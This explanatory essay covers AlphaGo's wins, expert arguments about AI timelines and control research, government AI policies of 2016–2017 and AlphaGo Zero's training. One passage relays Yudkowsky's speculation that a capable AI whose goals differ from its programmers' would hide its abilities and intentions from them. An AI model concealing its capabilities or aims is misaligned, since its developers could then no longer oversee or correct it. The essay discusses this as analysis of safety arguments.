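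Two other researchers told reporters there was no reason to be afraid. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, said in the AFP article that also quoted Russell, "I don't see why we would speak about fears." He thought the win raised hopes for fields such as health and space exploration. He was commenting on the match, and AFP did not quote him on whether control research should start early.

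Business Insider interviewed Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of Alberta, between the second and third games for *An AI expert says Google's Go-playing program is missing 1 key feature* (2016). He didn't think people should be scared, but thought they "should be paying attention". AlphaGo could rely on the rules of Go, he said, whereas in real life nobody provides the rules or the consequences of each action. Yet he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, thought it could well come by 2030, and said people needed to prepare, though he did not say how. His comments therefore give little support to the view that AlphaGo was irrelevant to safety, and his advice differs from Russell's mostly in tone.

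### Moves that looked like mistakes

Russell and Krakovna were reacting to when AlphaGo won, while Eliezer Yudkowsky was more interested in how it won. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), a Facebook post that FLI republished, he discussed moves that commentators had taken for errors in games they thought were close. He suspected that the games had not been close. Because AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, the board could look balanced to a professional while Lee's chances steadily shrank.

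Yudkowsky drew a rule from this for judging a much stronger player. If an expert thinks X is the best move and the program plays Y, the expert has probably overrated X or underrated Y. Even after seeing the move, the expert may not recognize that it is good. Yudkowsky compared the professionals to someone in the eleventh century looking at a diagram of an air conditioner. That person would dismiss the best available way of cooling a house because they didn't know how pressure and heat are related.

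His safety point was that people facing a more capable opponent may not notice anything wrong until they have lost. He did not think AlphaGo had concealed its strength, because the version DeepMind described in January trained and planned as if playing another AlphaGo and probably had no model of human beings. But he expected a sufficiently capable AI whose goals differed from its programmers' to have a reason to hide its ability and its intentions. He called AlphaGo an accidental illustration of how that might look from outside.

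AlphaGo then lost game four. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post. He now suspected that the program was "superhuman with bugs" and that a few of its moves had looked stupid because they were stupid. Anyone who had followed his rule in that game would have trusted bad moves. The loss may even make the safety point more practical, since observers who can't follow a system's good decisions will have trouble spotting the bad ones.

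The illustration is imperfect, though, because DeepMind could read AlphaGo's running estimate of its chance of winning, which favored the program by the middle of game two. According to Conn, Hassabis admitted that his team had not been very confident in the estimate and said it was not always correct. So some people had an early sign of who was winning but had not yet learned how far to trust it. A system that deceived its developers would be a harder case, and AlphaGo provides no evidence about it.

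Yudkowsky's post also discussed timing. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from one person to too many in only five months, the time between Fan's defeat and Lee's. He expected more general methods to follow the same course, with a promising result, a large investment by one company, and something much more consequential a few months later. He counted this as support for his side of an older dispute about how suddenly AI would go from human to far greater ability.

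### The argument in four steps

None of these researchers set out the whole argument. Russell came closest, and his remarks to AFP expand into four steps:

1. Experts expected the win at Go much later than it came.
2. They may therefore be expecting other AI abilities too late, including abilities that would make a system hard to control.
3. Research on controlling such systems takes years.
4. That research should therefore start sooner than the experts' forecasts would suggest.

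The first step is shaky because the few forecasts on record before AlphaGo conflicted, and none gave a probability. Even if experts did think an early win unlikely, how much follows from that depends on the other steps, as the examples below show with illustrative numbers.

### How much one early result should change a forecast

Take two hypotheses. On the first, expert forecasts of AI are sound, and a win as early as AlphaGo's had a 5% chance. On the second, the forecasts run slow, and the chance was 30%. Someone who thinks the hypotheses equally likely beforehand should update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two chances:

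$$\frac{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{early win})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{early win})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.30}{0.05}=6$$

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86%, so a single early result can justify a large change of mind.

The size of the change depends heavily on the 5%. Metaculus forecasters reportedly gave a 20 to 30% chance of a win in 2016 even before the Fan Hui news. If sound forecasts had implied 20%, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1 and the probability 60%. AlphaGo's win was therefore most informative for people who had been confident it wouldn't happen.

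Experts might also have underestimated progress in Go but not in AI generally, perhaps because the game was easier than it looked or because they did not foresee Google's investment. Suppose the 50% probability of "forecasts run slow" splits equally between "slow about AI in general" and "slow about Go only", and that an early win had a 30% chance under each.

| Hypothesis | Before the win | Chance of an early win | After the win |
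|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are sound | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Slow about AI in general | 25% | 30% | 43% |
| Slow about Go only | 25% | 30% | 43% |

Experts still probably underestimated progress in Go (86%). But the hypothesis that bears on dangerous abilities has a probability of only 43%. The date of the win can't distinguish it from the hypothesis that experts were wrong only about Go, because the win was equally likely under both. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, mainly about how the program worked.

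Yudkowsky (2017) wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue's victory had mostly taught people that a machine could play chess without techniques that carry over to other tasks, while AlphaGo looked like fairly general techniques applied to one game. He had made a similar argument in January 2016, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo: Mastering the ancient game of Go with Machine Learning* (2016) objected that it proved too much. When programs mastered checkers and chess, people could have said that search was the foundation of intelligence and the rest was engineering. The commenter added that humans can learn from a single example and while the world around them changes, neither of which any neural network of the time could do without a lot of task-specific engineering.

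Another participant replied that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for other kinds of thinking, so networks good at both images and Go might soon be good at nearly everything. The first commenter answered that a laptop also uses the same circuits for spreadsheets and video games, but that doesn't make the programs any more alike. A Go match could not settle the disagreement. Evidence that the method worked on other problems would have helped, but in early 2016 there was little beyond image recognition and Atari games.

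### One surprise among many forecasts

Experts make forecasts about many abilities, and the early arrivals get the attention. Suppose there are 20 milestones, each with a 5% chance of arriving very early, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Sound forecasts would therefore produce a striking surprise about two times in three.

This changes the Bayesian calculation. If forecasts ran slow, so that each of the 20 milestones had a 30% chance of coming early, at least one early arrival would be almost certain. Someone who learns only that at least one came early should therefore raise their probability that forecasts ran slow from 50% to about 61%, not to 86%. If they learn that exactly one came early, and that the other 19 could have done so but did not, they should lower it to about 2%, because slow forecasts would imply around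 six early arrivals.

In 2016 nobody could do this calculation properly for AI. Many of the relevant dates were still in the future, and there was no agreed list of forecasts to count. Newspapers are also unlikely to report that a robot still can't do something nobody expected it to do. The example's assumption of independence is doubtful too, because a method such as deep learning can make several abilities arrive early, so one surprise might be the first of several.

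Yudkowsky pointed out a related problem in the 2017 essay. People are unsure how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks to be solved will tend to be those whose difficulty they most overestimated. Suppose experts forecast that each of 20 tasks will take ten years, and they are right on average, but the actual times vary independently with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the first task will be solved after about four and a half years, more than five years early. A person who looked only at that task would conclude that the experts had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, although their forecasts were unbiased.

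That person could still learn from the early arrival that forecasts are often wrong by several years. A forecaster who had been confident about a date now has reason to allow for a wider range of dates, even without knowing whether predicted dates are generally too late.

### Why a wider range favors an earlier start

Suppose that research on controlling an advanced AI takes ten years, that it starts today, and that the date of the AI's arrival follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on year 30. The research comes too late if the AI arrives before year 10. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ years, the chance of that is

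$$P(T<10)=\Phi\left(\frac{10-30}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $T$ is the year of arrival and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $\sigma$ is 8 years, the chance is 0.6%. If it is 15, the chance is 9%. The average date has not moved, and a very late arrival has become just as much more likely as a very early one. But arriving in year 55 instead of year 45 makes no difference to whether the research is ready, so the two changes don't cancel.

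A higher risk is a reason to start safety work now only if starting now would reduce that risk more than starting later would.

| When the research starts | Chance it is too late, $\sigma$ = 8 | Chance it is too late, $\sigma$ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.6% | 9% |
| In ten years | 11% | 25% |
| Reduction from starting today | 10 points | 16 points |

Starting today is worth more when the date is more uncertain, as the fourth step of the argument requires. The normal curve slightly exaggerates this effect because, with a standard deviation of 15 years, it puts about 2% of the probability on dates that have already passed. Excluding those dates lowers the 9% to 7%.

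A more serious weakness is the assumption that a year of research today is as useful as a year of research later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, doubts that early work is useful at all. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) He argues that if AGI is a long way off, people will have completely re-engineered the world before it arrives, so nobody can say anything sensible today about the threats it might pose.

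To represent Brooks's objection in the example, suppose that work done before year 15 is useless because nobody knows what the systems will look like. The research will then be ready in year 25 whether it starts today or in year 15, so starting today gains nothing. With a standard deviation of 15 years, the research comes too late 37% of the time either way. AlphaGo's early win doesn't answer this objection, because the disagreement is about what early research can achieve. Yudkowsky cites three research agendas from 2014 to 2017 as evidence that useful work was already possible. If even part of that work carries over to later systems, an early start has some value.

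### What skill at Go implies about danger

The most common objection was that Go is a closed game. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, chance plays no part, and a program can generate as many practice games as its owner can pay for. A participant in the 2016 LessWrong thread called AlphaGo a big deal for Go but not a very big one for AGI, and doubted that the approach would work well where information is hidden or outcomes are uncertain. Skill at Go also doesn't imply harmful aims, and nothing in AlphaGo's training gave it goals outside the game.

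AI researcher Oren Etzioni made the point about general ability more forcefully in a February 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces with comments. He credited the win to the people at DeepMind, who framed the problem and designed the solution, while the machine "merely ran the algorithm". He thought this was why extending a success from one narrow task to the next takes years of work.

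Russell's argument was about how long people have to prepare, and it used AlphaGo as a test of how well forecasters predict progress. He did not claim that AlphaGo was dangerous or about to become so, which is the claim these points refute. In his argument, the general ability and the possible harm belong to some later system. The *Response* accepts that progress in games is far from conclusive evidence that human-level AI is coming soon, but still says preparation should begin.

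If AlphaGo is evidence only about forecasting, however, the case that advanced AI could do serious harm needs separate support. Let $h$ be the chance that such a system does serious harm if it arrives before the control research is ready. The overall risk is then $h$ times the chance that it arrives before the research is ready. In the example, widening the range of dates multiplies the risk by about 15 whatever $h$ is. If $h$ is 10%, the risk rises from 0.06% to 0.9%. If $h$ is one in ten thousand, the risk stays below one in 100,000, and someone who accepts that value of $h$ could reasonably do nothing. Ganascia and Russell could therefore agree on everything that happened in Seoul and still disagree about what to do next, if their estimates of $h$ differ enough.

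### Why Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm

Some people accept that control research will eventually be necessary but want to wait for a clear sign that advanced AI is close. Yudkowsky argues against waiting in his October 2017 essay on fire alarms.

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did not react or report it. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency, while all of them are trying to look calm.

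A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that the others have heard it, and can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky claims that there will be no such alarm for AGI. In his view, there may be many warning signs, but experts will be able to explain each one away, and nobody will be able to act on them without risking embarrassment.

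Much of his evidence is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people doing the work could be so wrong, outsiders had little hope of predicting when a breakthrough would come, because that depends on the few who know most. AlphaGo fits this pattern, since DeepMind did not disclose its win over Fan Hui for months.

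Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other expected programs to stay below 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Within months a paper reported up to 70%, up from 50 to 60%, so the prediction still held but by a much smaller margin. Yudkowsky concluded that experts who hesitate to say what will remain impossible for two years have no basis for confident predictions about the next ten.

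AlphaGo was his main example of smoke. People had told him that a machine mastering Go was one of the things they expected to see shortly before the end, and he changed his views when AlphaGo won. But he admitted he did not know whether a Go champion machine usually comes ten years before AGI. Finding out would take records from a thousand planets like Earth. Anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

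His recommendation does not depend on AlphaGo, either. He borrows Russell's analogy that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. On that view, control research was already needed before October 2015, and an early win at Go only made the reason for it easier to see.

### Replies to the essay

One LessWrong reader compared the historical examples to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The roller should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. That last forecast turns out wrong, but no better one was available. Another reader thought Go might have been like this, with no visible sign that a solution was near until it arrived. If a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment and the average wait is ten years, there is an 18% chance that it comes within two. Rémi Coulom's 2014 estimate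 of "another decade" could therefore have been reasonable but moderately unlucky. This undermines the charge that forecasters were incompetent, but a process like this gives no warning to anyone waiting for a signal.

In MetaFilter's discussion of the essay (2017), one commenter thought AI had the opposite history because it had been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. This is a fair criticism of the choice of examples, since flight and fission both arrived. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but he argues that the forecasters felt equally sure in both cases.

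In a 2020 article, Etzioni tried to supply the missing signals. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air, and said that success at Go was not one. He listed four: programs that formulate their own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors that can do the whole job, and an assistant such as Alexa that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Once a canary collapsed, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do.

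The *Response* disputes that last assumption. An AI able to do a doctor's whole job would already be close to human level, so the canary might collapse with little time left. A useful signal must precede the threat by at least as long as the preparations take. If control research needs ten years and the canary collapses four years before the threat arrives, people who wait for it will be six years late. Aryeh Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, likewise noted that people should start worrying much sooner unless there is ample time between the canaries and AGI. Etzioni gave no estimate of that interval.

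Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose signals. They ask experts to identify important milestones and work together to diagram how one leads to another. A milestone that opens the way to many others is a better candidate for a warning than one that is merely famous. This method could produce an agreed list before any of the milestones occur, making them harder to explain away afterwards. It still relies on the experts' understanding of how milestones are connected, which Go had given them reason to doubt.

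In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace rejected the fire alarm metaphor. She took Yudkowsky to mean that no future development will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable, and she argued that this is the wrong way to think about the public conversation. Concern about other dangers, such as climate change and the ozone hole, grew without any single moment that made it respectable. If the same is true of AI, a surprise like AlphaGo can matter by persuading some people and making the subject a little easier to raise, even if it convinces nobody who was determined to wait.

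In 2022 a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, tried to sound the alarm by publishing *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The writer soon retracted it as "rash and ill-conceived". The writer still stood by the probabilities given for roughly human-level AI, but no longer believed that pulling an alarm would lead people to coordinate.

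## How governments responded in 2016 and 2017

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game, South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, announced that her government would spend a trillion won on artificial intelligence over five years. Russell had called for research on controlling AI only days before, but Park's funding was for developing it. The United States and China also published national AI plans within the next sixteen months, and commentators have often described China's as a reaction to AlphaGo. Testing that kind of claim requires asking what the government would have done without the match, because the order of events alone can't establish a cause.

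### South Korea's trillion won

English-language reports put the Korean commitment at between $840 million and $863 million, or about $170 million a year. The figures probably differ because the reports used different exchange rates. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but its economy was roughly twelve times as large, so the Korean commitment was substantial for the country's size.

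The main project was a research center near Seoul. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, several private companies would set it up and the government would then pay for core research. Park also announced a council to recommend changes to how the country ran its research and development, to make it more productive.

The match had upset people in South Korea for more than one reason. South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* cites a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said that many people drank alcohol after one of Lee's defeats. Nature's report, quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, describes widespread concern over what AI could do, and headlines expressing worry that the country was falling behind in an important industry. Park's program addressed the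 worry about falling behind, and none of its reported aims concerned the control of advanced systems. She called AI a potential blessing for humanity and said the country was "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI in time.

Some academics complained that the money was going to industry. The South China Morning Post later cited analysts who thought Korean developers were still far behind those in China and the United States.

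Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* called the fund largely a response to Lee's defeat, and Park's own words support that. But a government can't design a five-year program with several corporate partners in two days. Schwit1's Slashdot post, *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'*, quotes Nature as reporting that it was unclear whether the money was new or already set aside for AI, and schwit1's own summary says Seoul "accelerated its plans". There is therefore strong evidence that AlphaGo affected the program's timing and presentation, but weak evidence that it affected the amount.

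APP's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund* reports that in March 2026 the science ministry planned to invest 10 trillion won in AI in a single year. That is fifty times the annual rate of Park's 2016 program, although the new money is investment through a state fund and not simply research spending. The stated goal was to create a Korean equivalent of the chipmaker Nvidia.

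### Ke Jie's defeat and China's plan

In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three of its games in Wuzhen against China's Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. Press reports said the authorities had told Chinese media not to show the games live. The government already blocked Google's search engine in mainland China, so the order may have had more to do with Google than with AlphaGo.

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan sets targets for three dates (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

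| Year | Intended position | Core AI industry, yuan | Related industries, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion.

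Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, did much to popularize the idea that AlphaGo prompted this plan. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* compared AlphaGo to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and the plan to President Kennedy's call for a Moon landing. Johnson likewise wrote in *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons* (2018) that the 2017 match confronted China with a "Sputnik moment". Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, applied the phrase to the 2016 match with Lee Sedol, but wrote only that the match appeared to have helped prompt the decision to draw up a plan.

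The dates are strong evidence against the 2017 version. Ke lost his last game on 27 May, and the plan's completion date is 8 July, six weeks later. The plan sets policy for thirteen years and covers research, industry, education, law and defense. Officials are very unlikely to have started drafting it after Wuzhen, though they might have adjusted an existing draft.

China already had an AI policy before the match with Lee. In May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, the government issued a three-year AI program to carry out a 2015 State Council document, according to the text in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The 2015 document can't have been a reaction to AlphaGo, because DeepMind kept its win over Fan Hui secret until January 2016, but the match with Lee could have hastened the three-year program. The 2017 plan lists this program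 as part of the groundwork already done, and USITO's *State Council Releases AI Development Plan* also connects the 2017 plan to existing policies on manufacturing and robotics.

The government's explanation of the plan doesn't rely on AlphaGo either. The plan's opening section, on China's strategic situation, attributes the new stage of AI to mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science. Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, gave a similar list when he presented the plan, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). This is only weak evidence that AlphaGo didn't influence the plan, because a Chinese state plan would be unlikely to credit an American company's product.

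China had reasons to invest in AI besides a Go match, including competition with other governments. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes a boom in Chinese AI investment, with self-driving car projects at many medium-sized technology companies and investors busy meeting chatbot startups. China's plan says that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and that China had to take the initiative. The United States had published its strategy nine months earlier.

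AlphaGo probably raised AI's priority among Chinese leaders, and the plan may have come sooner or aimed higher as a result. There is moderate evidence for this, but only weak evidence that China would have had no such plan without AlphaGo. The comparison with Sputnik can still hold, since the United States had already announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite. Sputnik made an existing program urgent and much larger, and the most anyone can reasonably claim is that AlphaGo did the same in China.

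The plan contains more about safety than South Korea's announcement did. It says that AI may disrupt employment, law, privacy and international relations, and calls for AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". China was to have its first AI laws by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI security (the Chinese word also means safety). But the dangers named in the plan's opening section are mostly social effects of AI in wide use, whereas Russell was worried about keeping control of systems much more capable than those of 2016. The plan sets numerical targets for the size of the industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030, but none for safety.

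### AlphaGo in Chinese military writing

AlphaGo's influence is easiest to document in the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army. Less than three weeks after the match with Lee, the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the games and what they meant for military command and decision-making.

Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that military thinkers thought AlphaGo showed that AI could handle strategy as complex as war demands. They fitted it into a theory, which Kania (2021) describes, that warfare is moving from an "informatised" form, which depends on information technology, to an "intelligentised" one, in which AI becomes just as important.

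Extrapolating from Go to war is a large step. The objection that Go is a closed game applies at least as strongly here, since nobody can fight millions of wars to train a network.

Some of the military writers also expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. According to Lawfare, a national-security publication, they thought keeping people involved in weapons decisions could then become a liability. If machines outpaced people, commanders might have to delegate more. This was nearly the opposite of the lesson Yudkowsky had drawn, since he took moves that professionals could not understand as a warning about systems that people can't supervise. Lawfare concluded that the military's response to AlphaGo raised questions about human control that nobody could yet answer.

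AlphaGo may still have had little effect on what the Chinese army bought or built. According to a Hoover Institution paper, China's reaction to the American "Third Offset Strategy" shaped its military's priorities for innovation. The Pentagon had launched that strategy in 2014 to keep its lead through new technology, including autonomous systems, so this influence began before AlphaGo. Kania worked from publicly available Chinese-language documents, which are much better evidence of what officers discussed than of what their leaders decided.

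### The White House report of October 2016

The US government's main statement, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), says that the pace of progress had surprised AI experts, but its example is image recognition and it does not mention AlphaGo. On a standard image recognition test where people get about 5% of answers wrong, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015.

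The accompanying research plan, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), does include the match. (NITRD is the federal program that coordinates computing research.) It lists six tasks and the year AI first surpassed people at each: chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari games in 2013, image recognition and speech recognition in 2015, and Go in 2016. It then says the pace of such milestones "appears to be increasing". The list fits that description, with one milestone before 2011 and five from then on, but it was compiled in hindsight and omits checkers and Othello. Programs had overtaken the best humans at both games by 1997. Adding them puts three milestones in the mid-1990s and makes the acceleration harder to see.

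The council was skeptical about general AI and thought human-level systems very unlikely within twenty years. It warned in a footnote that inferring a much broader range of abilities from success at one task is "tempting but incorrect". The warning wasn't specifically about Go, but it applies to anyone who thought AlphaGo showed that general AI was near. It applies less to Russell's argument, because he used the match to question forecasts of when abilities would arrive.

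The council's forecast that human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years, or by 2036, fits poorly with a survey it cites. Half of the AI researchers in that survey thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, and someone who gives even odds by 2040 would not normally call it very unlikely by 2036. The council fairly described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, but that uncertainty is also a reason to avoid saying "very unlikely".

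The White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If that is right, no surprise, however large, should change policy much.

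That depends on whether work on present systems also prepares people for much more capable ones. If it does, starting there does little harm. If the later systems need a separate discipline that takes many years to build, as Russell believed, then a government that takes the fears seriously should spend much more on that discipline than one that doesn't, even if both list the same research topics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still called the outcome "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. But none of the council's 23 recommendations set aside money for research on control.

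The evidence that AlphaGo caused any of this is weak. The administration announced a new subcommittee on machine learning on 3 May 2016, seven weeks after the match, and NITRD describes the subcommittee's purpose as coordinating federal work on AI. Rapid progress in image recognition and heavy investment by technology companies would have been enough reason to create it.

### Watching for milestones

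The council did take up one idea close to the argument about surprise. It wanted the government to monitor AI so as to get early warning of important changes, and it asked researchers which achievements would suggest that general AI was approaching. They suggested looking for:

- a single system that does a wide range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that handles all routine housecleaning as well as a person
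- one method that replaces several separate ones across a large area of application
- progress on a specific technical obstacle, most often *transfer learning*, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another much faster

AlphaGo fit none of these descriptions. It did one highly structured task and could not apply its skill at Go to anything else. An official using this list in March 2016 would have had no reason to raise an alarm, even if the result had come ten years early.

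The council recommended that its subcommittee keep the list of milestones up to date and report on them regularly to senior officials. It also recommended that the government watch for milestones abroad and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. It warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. For example, a committee that relied on published papers would have learned of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui months late, when everyone else did. Advance notice from companies could have prevented that delay, but they were free to ignore the request.

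The subcommittee existed before the report, and its duties already included watching for milestones. It still officially existed in October 2018, when the government's notice on *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (Gil, 2018) named it. There is little public sign that it tracked milestones. The administration changed in January 2017. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* covers research that federal agencies carried out, and its *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) lists research investment, computing resources, technical standards and training as key directives of the new administration's American AI Initiative. Officials may have received private briefings on milestones, but private briefings can't warn the public or other researchers. By contrast, the White House produced the follow-up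 report on automation and jobs that the council had recommended.

### The Asilomar principles

The clearest warning against overconfidence about AI's limits came from outside government. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and others together at Asilomar, California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI development. Organizers kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The "Capability Caution" principle is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus about them. Other principles are that planning should be proportionate to the risks and that developers should cooperate so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the principles.

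The principle is about how capable AI might eventually become, whereas the surprise at AlphaGo was about timing. AlphaGo is an obvious example of why such caution might be wise, since many people had thought a program of its strength was years away. But a forecaster who expected the Go win in 2026 had the date wrong without assuming any upper limit on AI's capabilities. The stated reason for the principle is disagreement among experts, which existed well before 2016.

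The institute had held a similar conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, nine months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. AlphaGo may have made participants at Asilomar more receptive, but the evidence that it led to the meeting or to the wording of the principle is weak. The principles were voluntary and did not commit any government to funding control research.

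## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the dispute over sudden takeoff

In October 2017, five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a stronger and simpler version that had learned without any human games. It began by playing random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

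The result revived a dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence that takeoff could be sudden, while Hanson thought it was hardly evidence either way. Their arguments depend on how the program learned and on what other programs the same method could produce.

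### Training a network on its own search

The original AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, some hand-designed board features, and fast rollouts. AlphaGo Zero has one network that takes a position $s$ and returns a vector $\mathbf{p}$, with a probability for each legal move, and an estimate $v$ of the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the input as 17 grids of zeros and ones, with eight for each player's stones over the last eight moves and one for whose turn it is. AlphaGo Zero does no rollouts, so its search relies entirely on $v$ to judge unfinished positions.

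The network is also a *residual* network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This makes very deep networks easier to train. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) reports that merging the two networks added about 600 Elo points and the residual design added another 600.

The training method uses the search as a teacher. A search that starts from the network's guesses usually finds better moves than the guesses alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search would conclude. The next search then starts from better guesses. With the settings that Plaat lists, one round goes as follows:

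1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The share of simulations that tried each move gives the search probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. For the first 30 moves the program picks at random according to these probabilities, and after that it plays the most-tried move. Random noise at the start of each search gives unlikely moves a chance.
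2. When a game ends, the program labels every position in it with the search probabilities and the result $z$, which is $+1$ if the player to move went on to win and $-1$ otherwise.
3. Training takes random positions from recent games and adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce the loss given below.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins at least 55%.

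The loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search. The third, scaled by the constant $c$, penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the player to move goes on to win. The numbers are made up, and the improvement is much larger than a single training step would give.

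| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Search probabilities and actual result | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Network after training | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Before training, the first term is $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$ and the second is 1.14, for a total of 1.95. After training, the terms are 0.49 and 0.85, for a total of 1.34. The network now assigns a higher probability to the move that the search ranked highest and a higher value to a position that led to a win.

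At first the untrained network gives the search no useful guidance, but the rules still determine who won each game. The network can therefore learn to evaluate positions near the end, and later searches can use those evaluations to assess earlier positions. Plaat thinks self-play is fast because the training examples get gradually harder. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, whereas a network that starts on expert games has to learn from difficult examples immediately.

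### Training time, games and hardware

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Plaat reports that the program took 36 hours to surpass AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. A second run used a network with twice as many residual blocks, lasted 40 days and produced about 30 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had won 60 straight games against professionals and then beaten Ke Jie.

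An 89% score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. The 100–0 result gives only a lower bound on the lead. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games and would win a hundred in a row about 5% of the time, so the lead was probably at least that large.

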